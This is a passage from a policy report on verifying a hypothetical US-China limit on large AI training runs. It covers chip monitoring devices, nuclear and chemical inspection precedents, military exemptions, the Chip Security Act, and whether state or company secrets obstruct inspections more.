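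The statement never uses the word "verification", though some signatories did. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that governments and companies needed to build the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The signatories can speak for commercial laboratories but not for the armed forces, whose chips would be harder to monitor.

### The double trust problem

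A monitoring device has to satisfy two parties who distrust each other. The host must be sure that nothing leaves the device except the agreed result, and that nobody can use it to switch off or corrupt the chips. The inspector must be sure that the result is true, even though the device sits in a building the host controls. The host may suspect a hidden transmitter in a device built by the inspector's side, while the inspector may suspect that a device built by the host would report compliance whatever the chips did.

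Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on how to verify warheads without exposing secrets. A warhead gives off gamma rays whose energies identify the plutonium inside, but the full measurement would also reveal details of its design, so the British-Norwegian information barrier shows only a pass or a fail. The two countries designed it together and kept it simple because neither the host nor the inspector could rely on a device that the other had built alone.

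In the 2009 exercise, Norway played the state with nuclear weapons and Britain played the inspector, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium. The trials suggested that inspectors could follow an object through dismantlement without learning its secrets. Seals and records could show that the object was the one the host had first presented, but not that it had been a real weapon. Inspectors also had no easy way to prove that a measuring device was unaltered after it had been in the host's hands, and the host would not want them to take home a device that had measured a real warhead.

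Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around part of this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Their method never records the secret, so it needs no barrier to hide it. The host secretly loads each detector in a grid with a starting count, and inspectors then shine neutrons through a warhead onto the grid. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through to one detector. The host loads that detector with 7,000, so the total comes to about 10,000. The host loads every other detector to reach the same total, so a genuine warhead produces a blank picture. If a fake lets 3,600 neutrons through to the first detector, the total is 10,600, well outside the chance variation of about 100.

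A dishonest host might load the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the suspect item and which on a reference warhead, perhaps one taken from a missile in service. A set loaded for the fake has a 50% chance of being used on the reference warhead, which would reveal the cheating. After five rounds, the chance of catching the host is 1 − (½)⁵, or 97%. Glaser, Goldston and colleagues later tested the physics on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes.

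The method works because every warhead of one type should look the same. AI jobs differ, so inspectors have nothing like a reference warhead to compare them with. Re-running a job is the nearest equivalent, since it compares the job with a repeat of itself and can report only whether the two match. But it uses computers, which can hide extra instructions far more easily than a passive neutron detector can. The device would also have to stay beside the chips doing secret work for years, much longer than a warhead measurement takes.

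Armed forces may find verification devices easier to accept if they are built with old technology. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier for warhead inspections around a 1970s processor, the kind used in the Apple II computer. The chip's designers could not have planned to cheat on a future warhead inspection, and its parts are large enough to examine. A modern AI chip can have up to 100 layers with features measured in nanometres, and Harack and colleagues point out that the techniques for checking its whole structure would destroy it. A power sensor or a device that computes commitments doesn't need to be that advanced, so factories with older equipment could make it.

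### China's dispute with Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents but published no technical evidence.

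Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025). He argued that a secret way into a chip is a weakness hackers could find, no matter who asked for it, and opposed suggestions in Washington to require one by law. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. That report is unlikely to have made Nvidia's denial more persuasive in Beijing.

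The Chinese government also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so the complaint may have been partly commercial. Even so, Beijing treated a proposal for location checks as a security threat, and Nvidia could not prove that its chips lacked a hidden function. A device under the reference agreement would at least be openly declared, and Chinese engineers would have helped to design it. China would have much less reason to accept a function that an American company had added to its chips on Washington's orders.

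### The American chip-security bills

Congress has considered the Chip Security Act, which would require a way of checking where exported AI chips are. The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to American Compass, a think tank that supports it. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the bill was due to go into an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed it.

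By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) covers the Asia provisions in both bills. The chip measure was still under negotiation in mid-November, and Rehman expected the final text in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

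The industry's position is less clear than its public statements suggest. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, Nvidia's representatives told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to a request to confirm this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location function gives attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chip, an objection that would also apply to a military data centre.

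The bill's supporters tried to answer such worries with Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's House sponsor offered to the defence bill in June. It states that the measure does not require a kill switch, or a location check that involves physical changes to the chip. Companies could instead use inspections or written assurances, if the Commerce Department accepted them.

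The amendment also exempts all chips inside the United States, including those in classified and commercial data centres. The department could waive the rules for chips abroad, but only if it found that the rules unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security interests and left a problem with competing foreign chips that export controls had not solved. The domestic exemption makes sense in a law against smuggling, but because of it, the bill's passage would be little evidence of whether the Pentagon would accept a device on its own chips, which the reference agreement would require.

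### Why a military might refuse

**Sabotage.** Some proposals go beyond monitoring and would let an outside authority stop the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* finds kill switches in four of the eight proposals it compares. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a digital confirmation of compliance. Armed forces would not want a rival to be able to withhold that confirmation in a crisis.

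The reference agreement doesn't need devices that can stop a chip, because it only requires warning. A sensor around a power cable can't stop a chip, and neither can a tap that only copies an optical signal. If the parties wanted a licensing system, Baker and colleagues suggest letting a few of the host's own chips issue the licences while the inspector watches. The host would need to keep spare licensing chips in well-guarded places, since an attack on those few chips could disable all the rest.

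Location reports from the devices could help an enemy target the site, and activity reports could show when the armed forces are busy. The agreement already requires the host to disclose where the reference site is, so a location check there would reveal little new. Activity reports are more sensitive because, if the site also analysed satellite images, a sudden rise in its workload might reveal an operation.

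The device could report much less than it measures. For example, it could report once a week whether any undeclared job had passed a quarter of the threshold. A 29-day run would reach that point after about seven days, and the next report would come within another seven, so the other side would have at least two weeks' warning before the run ended. The other side would learn nothing else about the site's activity, though a trigger set below the threshold would sometimes flag permitted jobs.

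For armed forces that won't disclose a data centre's location, Harack and colleagues suggest researching data centres built in containers, which inspectors would check before the host moved them somewhere secret. At 100 chips per container, the size mentioned earlier, the reference site would need a thousand containers. The idea seems better suited to small military systems than to frontier training.

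**Isolated networks.** Classified computers often have no connection to the outside world, so they can't answer a server that times their replies. Baker and colleagues would keep monitoring devices disconnected too, which would prevent a foreign government from sending commands to thousands of them at once. Inspectors could collect the results in person, or the device could use a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends such links to protect models from theft and manipulation in data centres that run finished models for national security work, and says builders could use proven technology today. On a monitoring device, a diode that only lets data out would also block incoming commands.

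The host would also have to limit what the device sends out. At one kilobyte a day, a device built to spy would need more than five million years to send a model of a trillion 16-bit weights, but it could send a password or a short list of dates on the first day. The host would therefore want each message to have a fixed form that its own staff could predict and check.

**Control by the supplier.** An army that buys its AI chips abroad already depends on a foreign designer, and relying on signed reports from those chips would require it to trust that designer further. When the host makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, the inspector worries about having to trust the host's design. Devices outside the chip avoid much of this problem because the two states could agree on one simple design for both to use, publish it, watch each other's manufacturing, scan the finished devices and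 take apart a random sample.

The random sample protects the inspector much better than the host. Suppose the reference site has one device on each of its 12,500 servers. To hide a threshold run within a year, the host would have to falsify the readings from at least 8% of them, and dismantling 28 would give inspectors a 90% chance of finding a doctored one. But a single bugged device might be enough to steal a secret. If only one is bugged, dismantling 28 gives the host a 0.2% chance of finding it, and the host would have to destroy 11,250 to have a 90% chance. The host therefore has to rely mostly on scanning every device and controlling what comes out.

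These replies make refusal harder to justify at a training centre, at least for simple devices outside the chip. However, *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open whether outside devices can verify every kind of chip, and Baker and colleagues expect them to have sizeable margins of error. More precise methods need deeper access to the host's chips, which its security officers have the most reason to oppose. No armed force has publicly agreed to put verification devices on its classified AI chips, so the evidence on what they would accept comes from the verification of missiles and warheads. At Votkinsk, Soviet officials accepted an American X-ray machine, but only after a long delay.

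### Chips in weapons

Monitoring AI chips would be harder on drones than in a training centre, which stays in one place and has room for guards, meters and visiting engineers. A drone moves, its position is often secret, and it may carry only one chip. A monitoring device would add weight and could fail or give off a signal in combat. Inspectors would also need access to thousands of drones, many of them near a front line.

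Harack and colleagues find that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face "severe political challenges". They think an agreement on AI-enabled weapons could be verified only to a very limited extent today, and they expect verification to remain limited even after five years of serious effort. The main obstacle is that armed forces don't want rivals to know how their weapons behave, and better hardware would not remove it.

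The reference agreement can exempt these chips at little risk. If an army had 100,000 drones, each with a chip a hundredth as powerful as an H100, their combined computing power would equal that of 1,000 H100s. Even if someone could link them all, they would take about eight years to complete a threshold run. But verifying an agreement about what the drones do, such as the promise of human involvement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, would require evidence from the weapons themselves.

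## What is lost when national security work is exempt

A government that won't accept inspectors or monitoring devices at its classified data centres could still sign an agreement that exempts them. The reference agreement, as described so far, covers classified training runs as well as civilian ones. If it covered only civilian AI, neither state would have to let its rival into its classified data centres, but neither would get any warning of a training run in the other's.

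Existing laws and treaties exempt sensitive work in three ways. Under a scope exclusion, the agreement doesn't apply to the work. Under an access exclusion, the agreement applies to the work, but the state can close particular places to inspectors. Under a declared withdrawal, the state takes material out of inspection for a stated purpose and reports how much it took.

With a scope exclusion, the owner of the reference site would not have to disclose it. With an access exclusion, a rival might learn that the site existed but could not enter it. With a declared withdrawal, the rival would learn that 100,000 chips had gone to military work, and the chips would have to return to monitoring when that work ended.

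### Military AI in European law

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Act's *Recital 24* justifies this partly by noting that defence policy is subject to international law.

The main European treaty on AI also excludes national defence. It is a convention on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe (2024), a body of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Governments that join also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption and notes that it applies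 to any type of organisation. The EU plans to carry out the convention through the AI Act and other EU law, according to a proposal on EU Monitor, so work that is exempt from one will often be exempt from the other.

The AI Act exempts only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so if a company sells the same model to an army and a bank, the act still covers the bank's use. But officials may disagree about what national security includes. Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, and SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* raises the worry that a government can call almost anything national security.

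The Council of Europe's convention also exempts research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption makes sense in a human rights treaty, since an unreleased model is not usually used to make decisions about people. In the reference agreement, the same clause would exempt nearly every training run, civilian or military, because training comes before release.

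The two European texts can still serve their purpose despite these gaps because they mainly protect people from harmful uses of AI. A job applicant doesn't lose protection when an army trains a secret model. The reference agreement, however, is supposed to give each state warning of the other's large training runs, so it needs to cover secret runs.

### The American exclusion from nuclear inspections

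Under the Additional Protocol it signed with the IAEA in 1998, the United States has sole discretion to exclude activities, places and information of direct national security significance from IAEA access, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004). The department responsible for the work decides what to exclude. The exclusion can even cover some activities at civil nuclear sites.

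In practice this is close to a scope exclusion, because the United States does not declare the places it closes to inspectors. In the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*, Congress finds that the government will neither allow inspections of such places nor declare information about them. A later section of the Code applies this rule to current and former Defense and Energy Department sites.

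The IAEA could accept the exclusion because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. Inspectors look for secret weapons programmes in countries that have promised not to have any, so the committee thought they had little to discover in the United States. Neither party to the reference agreement would have this special status. The United States and China would each want to know about the other's training runs.

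### Fuel for submarines

The NPT forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons but not to build nuclear-powered submarines. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, therefore lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than weapons:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity and confirms that the material will not go into weapons and that no promise of peaceful use applies to it.
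2. The state and the IAEA agree on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material.
4. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree to the timing and the reporting. It doesn't approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it.

Australia is negotiating such an arrangement for the submarines it plans to acquire under AUKUS, its defence partnership with Britain and the United States. In 2025 the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna told the IAEA's Board that Australia's partners could transfer nuclear material only once the arrangement was in place. In June 2026 the mission said talks were continuing.

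Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, calls the rule a loophole. He expects the submarine programmes of Australia, Brazil and South Korea to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium outside safeguards. Some of it will be weapons-grade. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one bomb, so a tonne would be enough for forty.

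The AUKUS partners reply in *AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025) that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion. An earlier statement, *Australia's naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), promises that the arrangement "will not remove nuclear material from IAEA oversight". The model rule entitles the IAEA only to reports on the material's quantity and composition, so any further checks will depend on what Australia agrees to.

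Australia's submarine reactors should make diversion difficult. They will arrive as welded units with enough fuel for the submarine's whole life, so anyone who wanted the uranium would have to cut one open. Chips have no such protection, so a government could withdraw 100,000 of them from inspection to analyse intercepted messages and train a model on the same chips that day.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not exempt military sites from challenge inspections, but it allows managed access, which lets the inspected state protect sensitive information unrelated to chemical weapons. The Convention bans chemical weapons for every member, so no government can claim that its chemical weapons are a legitimate secret. Armed forces will continue to use AI lawfully, so they have a better argument for an exemption.

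### Two million exempt chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A tenth of that would be 2 million, enough to fill twenty reference sites and more than OpenAI was using at the time. Epoch AI roughly estimates that only 12 to 16 million of those sold were running, and exempting a tenth of these would cover twelve to sixteen reference sites.

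| Exempt share of 20 million | H100-equivalents | Reference sites | Time for 10²⁶ operations if all work together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000,000 | 20 | about 35 hours |
| 1% | 200,000 | 2 | about 14 days |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 0.2 | about 145 days |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 0.02 | about 4 years |

Nobody is likely to connect 2 million chips for one run of this size, but twenty reference sites working separately could complete about 250 threshold runs a year.

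Exempting the same percentage of chips would also free very different amounts of compute for the two parties. By the ownership estimates given earlier, five American companies hold about 14 million H100-equivalents and Chinese customers about 1.12 million. A 10% exemption would therefore free the equivalent of fourteen reference sites for the United States and just over one for China. Beijing would be unlikely to consider that equal, but Washington would have reason to worry too, because 112,000 chips can finish a threshold run in 26 days. Exempting 100,000 chips on each side would look fairer, but it would free 9% of China's chips and less than 1% of America's.

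An exemption set as a percentage also grows with the industry. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, a tenth of it would now be 6 million H100-equivalents.

### Whether the rest of the agreement would still be useful

A critic could argue that exempting secret work makes the whole agreement worthless. A state that wants to hide a training run will put it where inspectors can't go. If the exempt chips are enough for the run, or the state can add more without anyone noticing, declarations of civilian runs will give its rival no warning of the runs the rival fears most.

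A tenth of all chips is plainly enough to cross the threshold. According to Epoch AI, a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at once. But a state can cross the threshold without taking the lead. The largest site in the world in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months. At that pace, it would now hold more than a million. A state whose only exempt site was the reference site would have far less compute than the leading companies, and would need much better methods to overtake them. A government that mainly feared a decisive lead might tolerate an exemption of that size, but one that wanted notice of every large run would not.

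A state's ability to enlarge the exemption secretly depends on where it gets the extra chips. It could easily reclassify civilian sites. Under the 1977 American agreement with the IAEA, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States can remove facilities from the list open to inspection as it "deems appropriate". A government could do much the same with AI by signing a classified contract with a cloud company. But if inspectors were monitoring the civilian chips, they would notice 100,000 of them being withdrawn from monitoring.

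Chips that were never on any list are harder to deal with, because the exemption gives the state an excuse for them. In the earlier example, an alarm raised the chance of a secret site from 10% to 64%, partly because analysts would raise one only 5% of the time if the state was honest. Suppose honest states may also have undeclared military sites, and this figure rises to 50%. The same alarm would then raise the chance of a violation only to

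(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.08 ÷ 0.53, or about 15%.

A duty to list the locations of exempt sites would remove the excuse, since an unlisted site would again be a violation.

For now, partial coverage would still give some warning. As long as American agencies get their frontier models from commercial developers, China would learn about most of the models those agencies were going to use from notice of civilian training runs.

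An exemption would give a state a new reason to move its most sensitive training runs to exempt sites. Monitoring 90% of the state's chips would reveal about 90% of its runs only if it spread them randomly across all its chips. Similarly, the 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests, and both superpowers went on testing underground for decades. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop either side from developing new weapons.

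### What an exemption can buy, and how to limit it

Nuclear inspections might have spread much more slowly without an American exemption. In 1967 Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected to a draft NPT that required inspections only in countries like theirs, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Application of Safeguards in the United States*. President Johnson then offered to open American nuclear sites to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. The Senate committee considered this offer critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan. It also thought many states had signed Additional Protocols early because the United States had signed one. By March 2004, 39 of these protocols were in force.

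That bargain brought inspectors into many countries in return for an exemption that hid no violation. An AI agreement between only two parties, both exempting their secret work, would gain much less. The exemption could still be worth accepting if the alternative was no agreement, especially if the parties limited it.

Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state can have up to one kilogram of plutonium exempted from inspection, an eighth of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. About 8,000 H100-equivalents can complete a threshold run in a year, so an equally cautious cap would be 1,000, which would take eight years. But an intelligence agency that had been using the reference site could do little with 1,000 chips. A cap high enough for serious military work would probably also allow a threshold run.

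Scher and Thiergart propose slow links between groups of chips, which could ease this conflict. With these links, exempt chips could analyse images or answer questions but could not easily train a large model together. However, someone would have to check the cables, so the site could not stay completely closed.

The parties could also declare their total exempt capacity, as the submarine rule requires for uranium. Without visits, a rival could check this figure only by estimating the state's total chips and subtracting the monitored ones. If the American total is 14 million, a 5% error is 700,000 chips, or seven reference sites. To enforce a cap of 100,000, China would have to know the American total to within about 0.7%. Complete factory records might make that possible, but today's public estimates are far less accurate.

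Exemptions can shrink as states become more comfortable with inspection. The American protocol lets the government offer managed access where it could refuse entry, for example at a military site that also does unclassified civil work. The Senate committee reported in 2004 that every IAEA inspection in the United States since 1993 had been at the government's request, to safeguard nuclear material it no longer needed for defence. An AI agreement could start with all classified sites exempt and end the exemptions one at a time as monitoring devices improved. To stop states from quietly restoring exemptions, it could require them to give several months' notice before removing any chips from monitoring.

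The loss also depends heavily on whether the exemption covers weapons or data centres. Exempting the chips in drones would lose little, since Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for AI in weapons to be hard to verify anyway. An exemption for everything a government classifies would cover the reference site, and the government could widen the exemption by classifying more.

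## Whether state secrets or company secrets obstruct inspection more

Governments exempt military work from inspection because they assume state secrets are the most dangerous to expose. Companies also have secrets to protect, and in the United States they have constitutional rights that a government department lacks. Suppose a listed company builds the reference site and later sells it to the defence ministry, which keeps the same chips, cables and 29-day runs. Inspectors would want the same evidence from both owners.

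### One site, two owners

| Question | Listed company | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Who can consent to inspection? | Its managers, within the limits of their contracts with customers and suppliers | The government, if its security agencies agree or its leaders overrule them |
| What law stands in the way? | Limits on searching private premises | Secrecy law, which the government can usually relax |
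| Who bears the loss if a secret escapes? | Mainly shareholders | The armed forces, and the public they defend |
| Who gains from refusing? | The company, which keeps its methods safe | The agency whose secrets are at the site |

A ministry and a company can both gain from refusing inspection, but only the ministry belongs to the government that gets information by granting access. Under what NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the "golden rule" of multilateral arms control, a treaty's rights and duties apply equally to all its members. So if the American government opens the ministry's site, its analysts learn about Chinese sites in return. A company that opens its site takes a risk so that its government can learn about those sites.

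However, companies are easier to compensate for leaked secrets than states are. If an inspection has a 1% chance of leaking a training method worth $5 billion, the expected loss is $50 million, which a government could cover if it valued the agreement. No payment would make up for revealing how an army plans its operations.

The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets companies sue the government for harm that inspectors cause. An AI company might struggle to use this right, because it would have to show that inspectors, rather than a hacker or a departing employee, had leaked a secret method.

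### Searching private premises

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally needed a warrant if the owner refused to let them in. It also held that the government could get a warrant for a routine inspection without evidence of a violation, by showing that it had chosen the site under a neutral plan.

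Congress followed this distinction when it wrote the rules for chemical inspections. The U.S. Code's *Warrants* section requires the government to ask the owner or operator for consent first. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant. A judge "shall promptly issue" one if the government swears, among other things, that the Convention is in force and covers the site. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause and a specific description of the place to be searched. Wilfully refusing an authorised inspection is unlawful.

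The constitution therefore protects a company most when inspectors come because of a suspicion. The Convention sets no standard of proof for a challenge request, but an American judge would have to apply one. A judge would be unlikely to accept thermal images of busy chips as probable cause, because they are only weak evidence of an undeclared run. The government would not need a warrant to let inspectors into the ministry's site, because it owns the building.

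The same law protects state secrets more simply, by letting the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security, although the Convention gives members no such right. A defence ministry therefore has only to persuade the president, while a company has to rely on a court, which may rule against it.

An AI agreement could use the same two kinds of warrant, with routine visits to every large declared site so that inspectors would seldom have to prove a suspicion. Governments could also get consent in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. A company that had agreed to inspections in order to buy chips would find it harder to object later.

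In China, courts would be unlikely to stop an inspection that the leadership wanted, but the state can treat a company's papers as state secrets. For more than a decade, Beijing kept American inspectors from fully examining the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly because the papers might contain such secrets. It gave them access in 2022. The secrecy law had not changed in the inspectors' favour, but Congress had passed a law threatening to remove the companies from American exchanges if Beijing kept refusing.

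### Why state secrets may be easier to work around

A government can open its own sites to inspectors with a single order, but it has to bind companies through laws that they can challenge in court. A ministry also knows better than a company what to hide. American classified documents are marked to show which passages are secret and at what level, and classification guides list which facts about a project officials must protect. Before a visit, staff can use the guide to decide which equipment to cover. Companies label some of their secrets too, but an experienced competitor may learn a lot from things nobody thought to label, such as the layout of a production line. The ministry's advantage shrinks if officials have marked nearly everything secret.

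Governments have procedures for giving secrets to foreigners as well. The strictest American ones cover the nuclear information known as Restricted Data. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government can share it with another state only under an agreement for cooperation:

1. The two governments agree on what they will share, for what purpose and for how long.
2. The other state guarantees that it will protect the data and won't pass them to anyone unauthorised.
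3. The president determines in writing that the agreement will promote the common defence and security and will not put them at unreasonable risk.
4. The agreement goes to Congress, which has a set period in which it can pass a law to block it.

The United States has used such agreements mainly with allies, especially Britain. In 1994 Congress expanded the law to let the government also share Restricted Data to account for weapons material and verify treaties. American officials then tried to negotiate an agreement with Russia allowing the two countries to exchange data on their warhead stockpiles. The United States now had a legal way to share its secrets, but Russia was unwilling to make the exchange and broke off the talks in 1995.

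Secrets about AI would mostly be ordinary classified information, which has more flexible rules. An interagency committee sets the policy on disclosing classified military information to foreign governments and can grant exceptions. It normally expects the recipient to protect the information about as well as the United States does, and China would have trouble meeting that test. For the reference agreement, it would be simpler to declassify the few facts that inspectors need, such as the number of chips and the dates of large runs.

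### Why a security agency may still refuse

These procedures help only if officials are willing to use them, and officials have strong personal reasons not to. An official can go to prison for leaking a secret, but rarely faces even the administrative penalties that exist for classifying a harmless document. A security officer who approves a foreign visit may also get the blame if a secret leaks, while nobody is likely to blame the officer for refusing the visit if the agreement fails.

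A company has to show some of its work to customers, auditors or regulators to do business, so its managers must weigh secrecy against other needs. A security agency has much less need to show its work to outsiders. It can also block a visit that every other department wants, unless the country's leader intervenes, as Gorbachev did over missile inspections.

Leaked state secrets can also do more harm than leaked company secrets. A company whose rival learns how it trains its models may lose customers and its lead of a few months. If a ministry's AI site also analyses intercepted messages, a leak could reveal which enemy codes the ministry can read, and the enemy might change them before a war. A small chance of losing that intelligence can outweigh a large chance of a commercial loss. The ministry also doesn't have to prove to outsiders that the danger is real.

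### How the biological weapons protocol failed

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to negotiate a protocol that would add inspections to it. The draft would have required states to declare each year the sites most useful to a weapons programme. It provided for investigations of suspected violations and for visits to declared sites that were not under suspicion.

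American drug companies objected mainly to these last visits. BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* quotes a 1998 position paper in which their trade association, PhRMA, argued that inspections could mean losing proprietary information, damage companies' reputations and raise the price of medicines. A single strain of bacteria can represent much of a company's investment, and an inspector might be able to carry a sample away. The companies had also become warier in 1994, after the State Department mishandled a visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana.

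PhRMA accepted some forms of inspection. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) sets out a joint position of PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Both organizations supported yearly declarations and investigations of suspected violations, but they disagreed about visits not prompted by suspicion, which FAS considered essential. Both also wanted American law to let a plant's managers, rather than the government, decide what inspectors could see, because the managers know which information is confidential and how else to answer an inspector's question.

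On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft Biological Weapons Protocol and said no changes could save it. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, gave the reasons in a speech reprinted in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would “Not Achieve its Objectives”* (2001). He said the protocol's visits would put business secrets at risk, since even a plant's capacity could reveal the size of its market. But he also said the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and so the most national security information to lose. He argued that declarations broad enough to cover all biodefence work would make that risk "truly unbearable", while narrower ones would let a cheat hide work at undeclared sites.

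His other main argument, which had little to do with secrecy, was that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and that their number and locations kept changing. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information. The talks soon collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*), and NTI (2025) finds that the Convention still lacks robust ways to assess compliance.

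At a press conference that day, Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter (International Information Programs, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He would have had reason to say so even if it were false, but critics of the decision partly agreed with him. In *Allergic Reaction*, Rosenberg argued that officials had encouraged the industry's complaints and used them "as a shield" for their own concerns. She had campaigned for the protocol, but she had some good evidence. European drug companies, many of them part of the same multinationals, had worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol. Other countries had reported on 12 trial visits and concluded each time that hosts could protect confidential information.

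The American government had also weakened the draft to protect its own work. According to Rosenberg, it insisted on loopholes that limited the declaration of biodefence sites, then complained that the draft did not cover all relevant sites. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) makes the same point. Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon had demanded limits on inspections of biodefence installations. Some of the secret work was awkward as well as sensitive. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy.

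The protocol might have failed even if the United States had not rejected it. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, points out that Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, and that Pakistan demanded a right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds. Ward had been deputy head of the American delegation and was partly defending its record. Pearson and colleagues count more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states as supporting the chairman's text that week, but those states supported it as a basis for a final decision, which left them room to make further demands.

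Company secrecy therefore weakened the protocol, but it was probably not the main reason for its rejection. The draft already banned sampling during ordinary visits and gave hosts control over access, and Congress could have protected companies further. Biodefence secrecy explains more of the rejection, because Mahley said no version of the declarations would both protect that work and detect cheating. Officials also doubted that inspectors would find anything, which may have mattered as much because it made any risk to secrets seem pointless. Nobody outside the government can weigh these reasons precisely, because it never published its internal review, which reportedly found 38 problems with the text.

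### Why chemical companies helped the inspectors

American chemical companies had similar worries about trade secrets but helped write the inspection rules. A 1997 White House fact sheet, reproduced in FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*, reports that the Chemical Manufacturers Association tested the procedures in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants. The association's members made more than 90% of the country's basic chemicals. Its president, Fred Webber, told senators that the industry had at first shared many of the concerns of the treaty's critics.

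The companies had a lot to lose if the United States stayed out. The Convention restricts trade in chemicals with non-members, and the association estimated that this would put $500–600 million of trade a year at risk. The burden of joining was small by comparison. The White House expected the treaty to cover fewer than 2,000 American companies. More than 90% of them would do little more than fill in a two-page form each year, and only about 140 were likely to face routine inspections. The White House fact sheet was meant to persuade senators, so it may have understated the burden.

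*Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* (Winzoski, 2011) stresses reputation instead. Scandals such as Agent Orange, the toxic defoliant used in Vietnam, had badly damaged chemical companies, and helping to ban chemical weapons was a way to repair their image. The two explanations are compatible, since in both of them companies got something in return for opening their plants.

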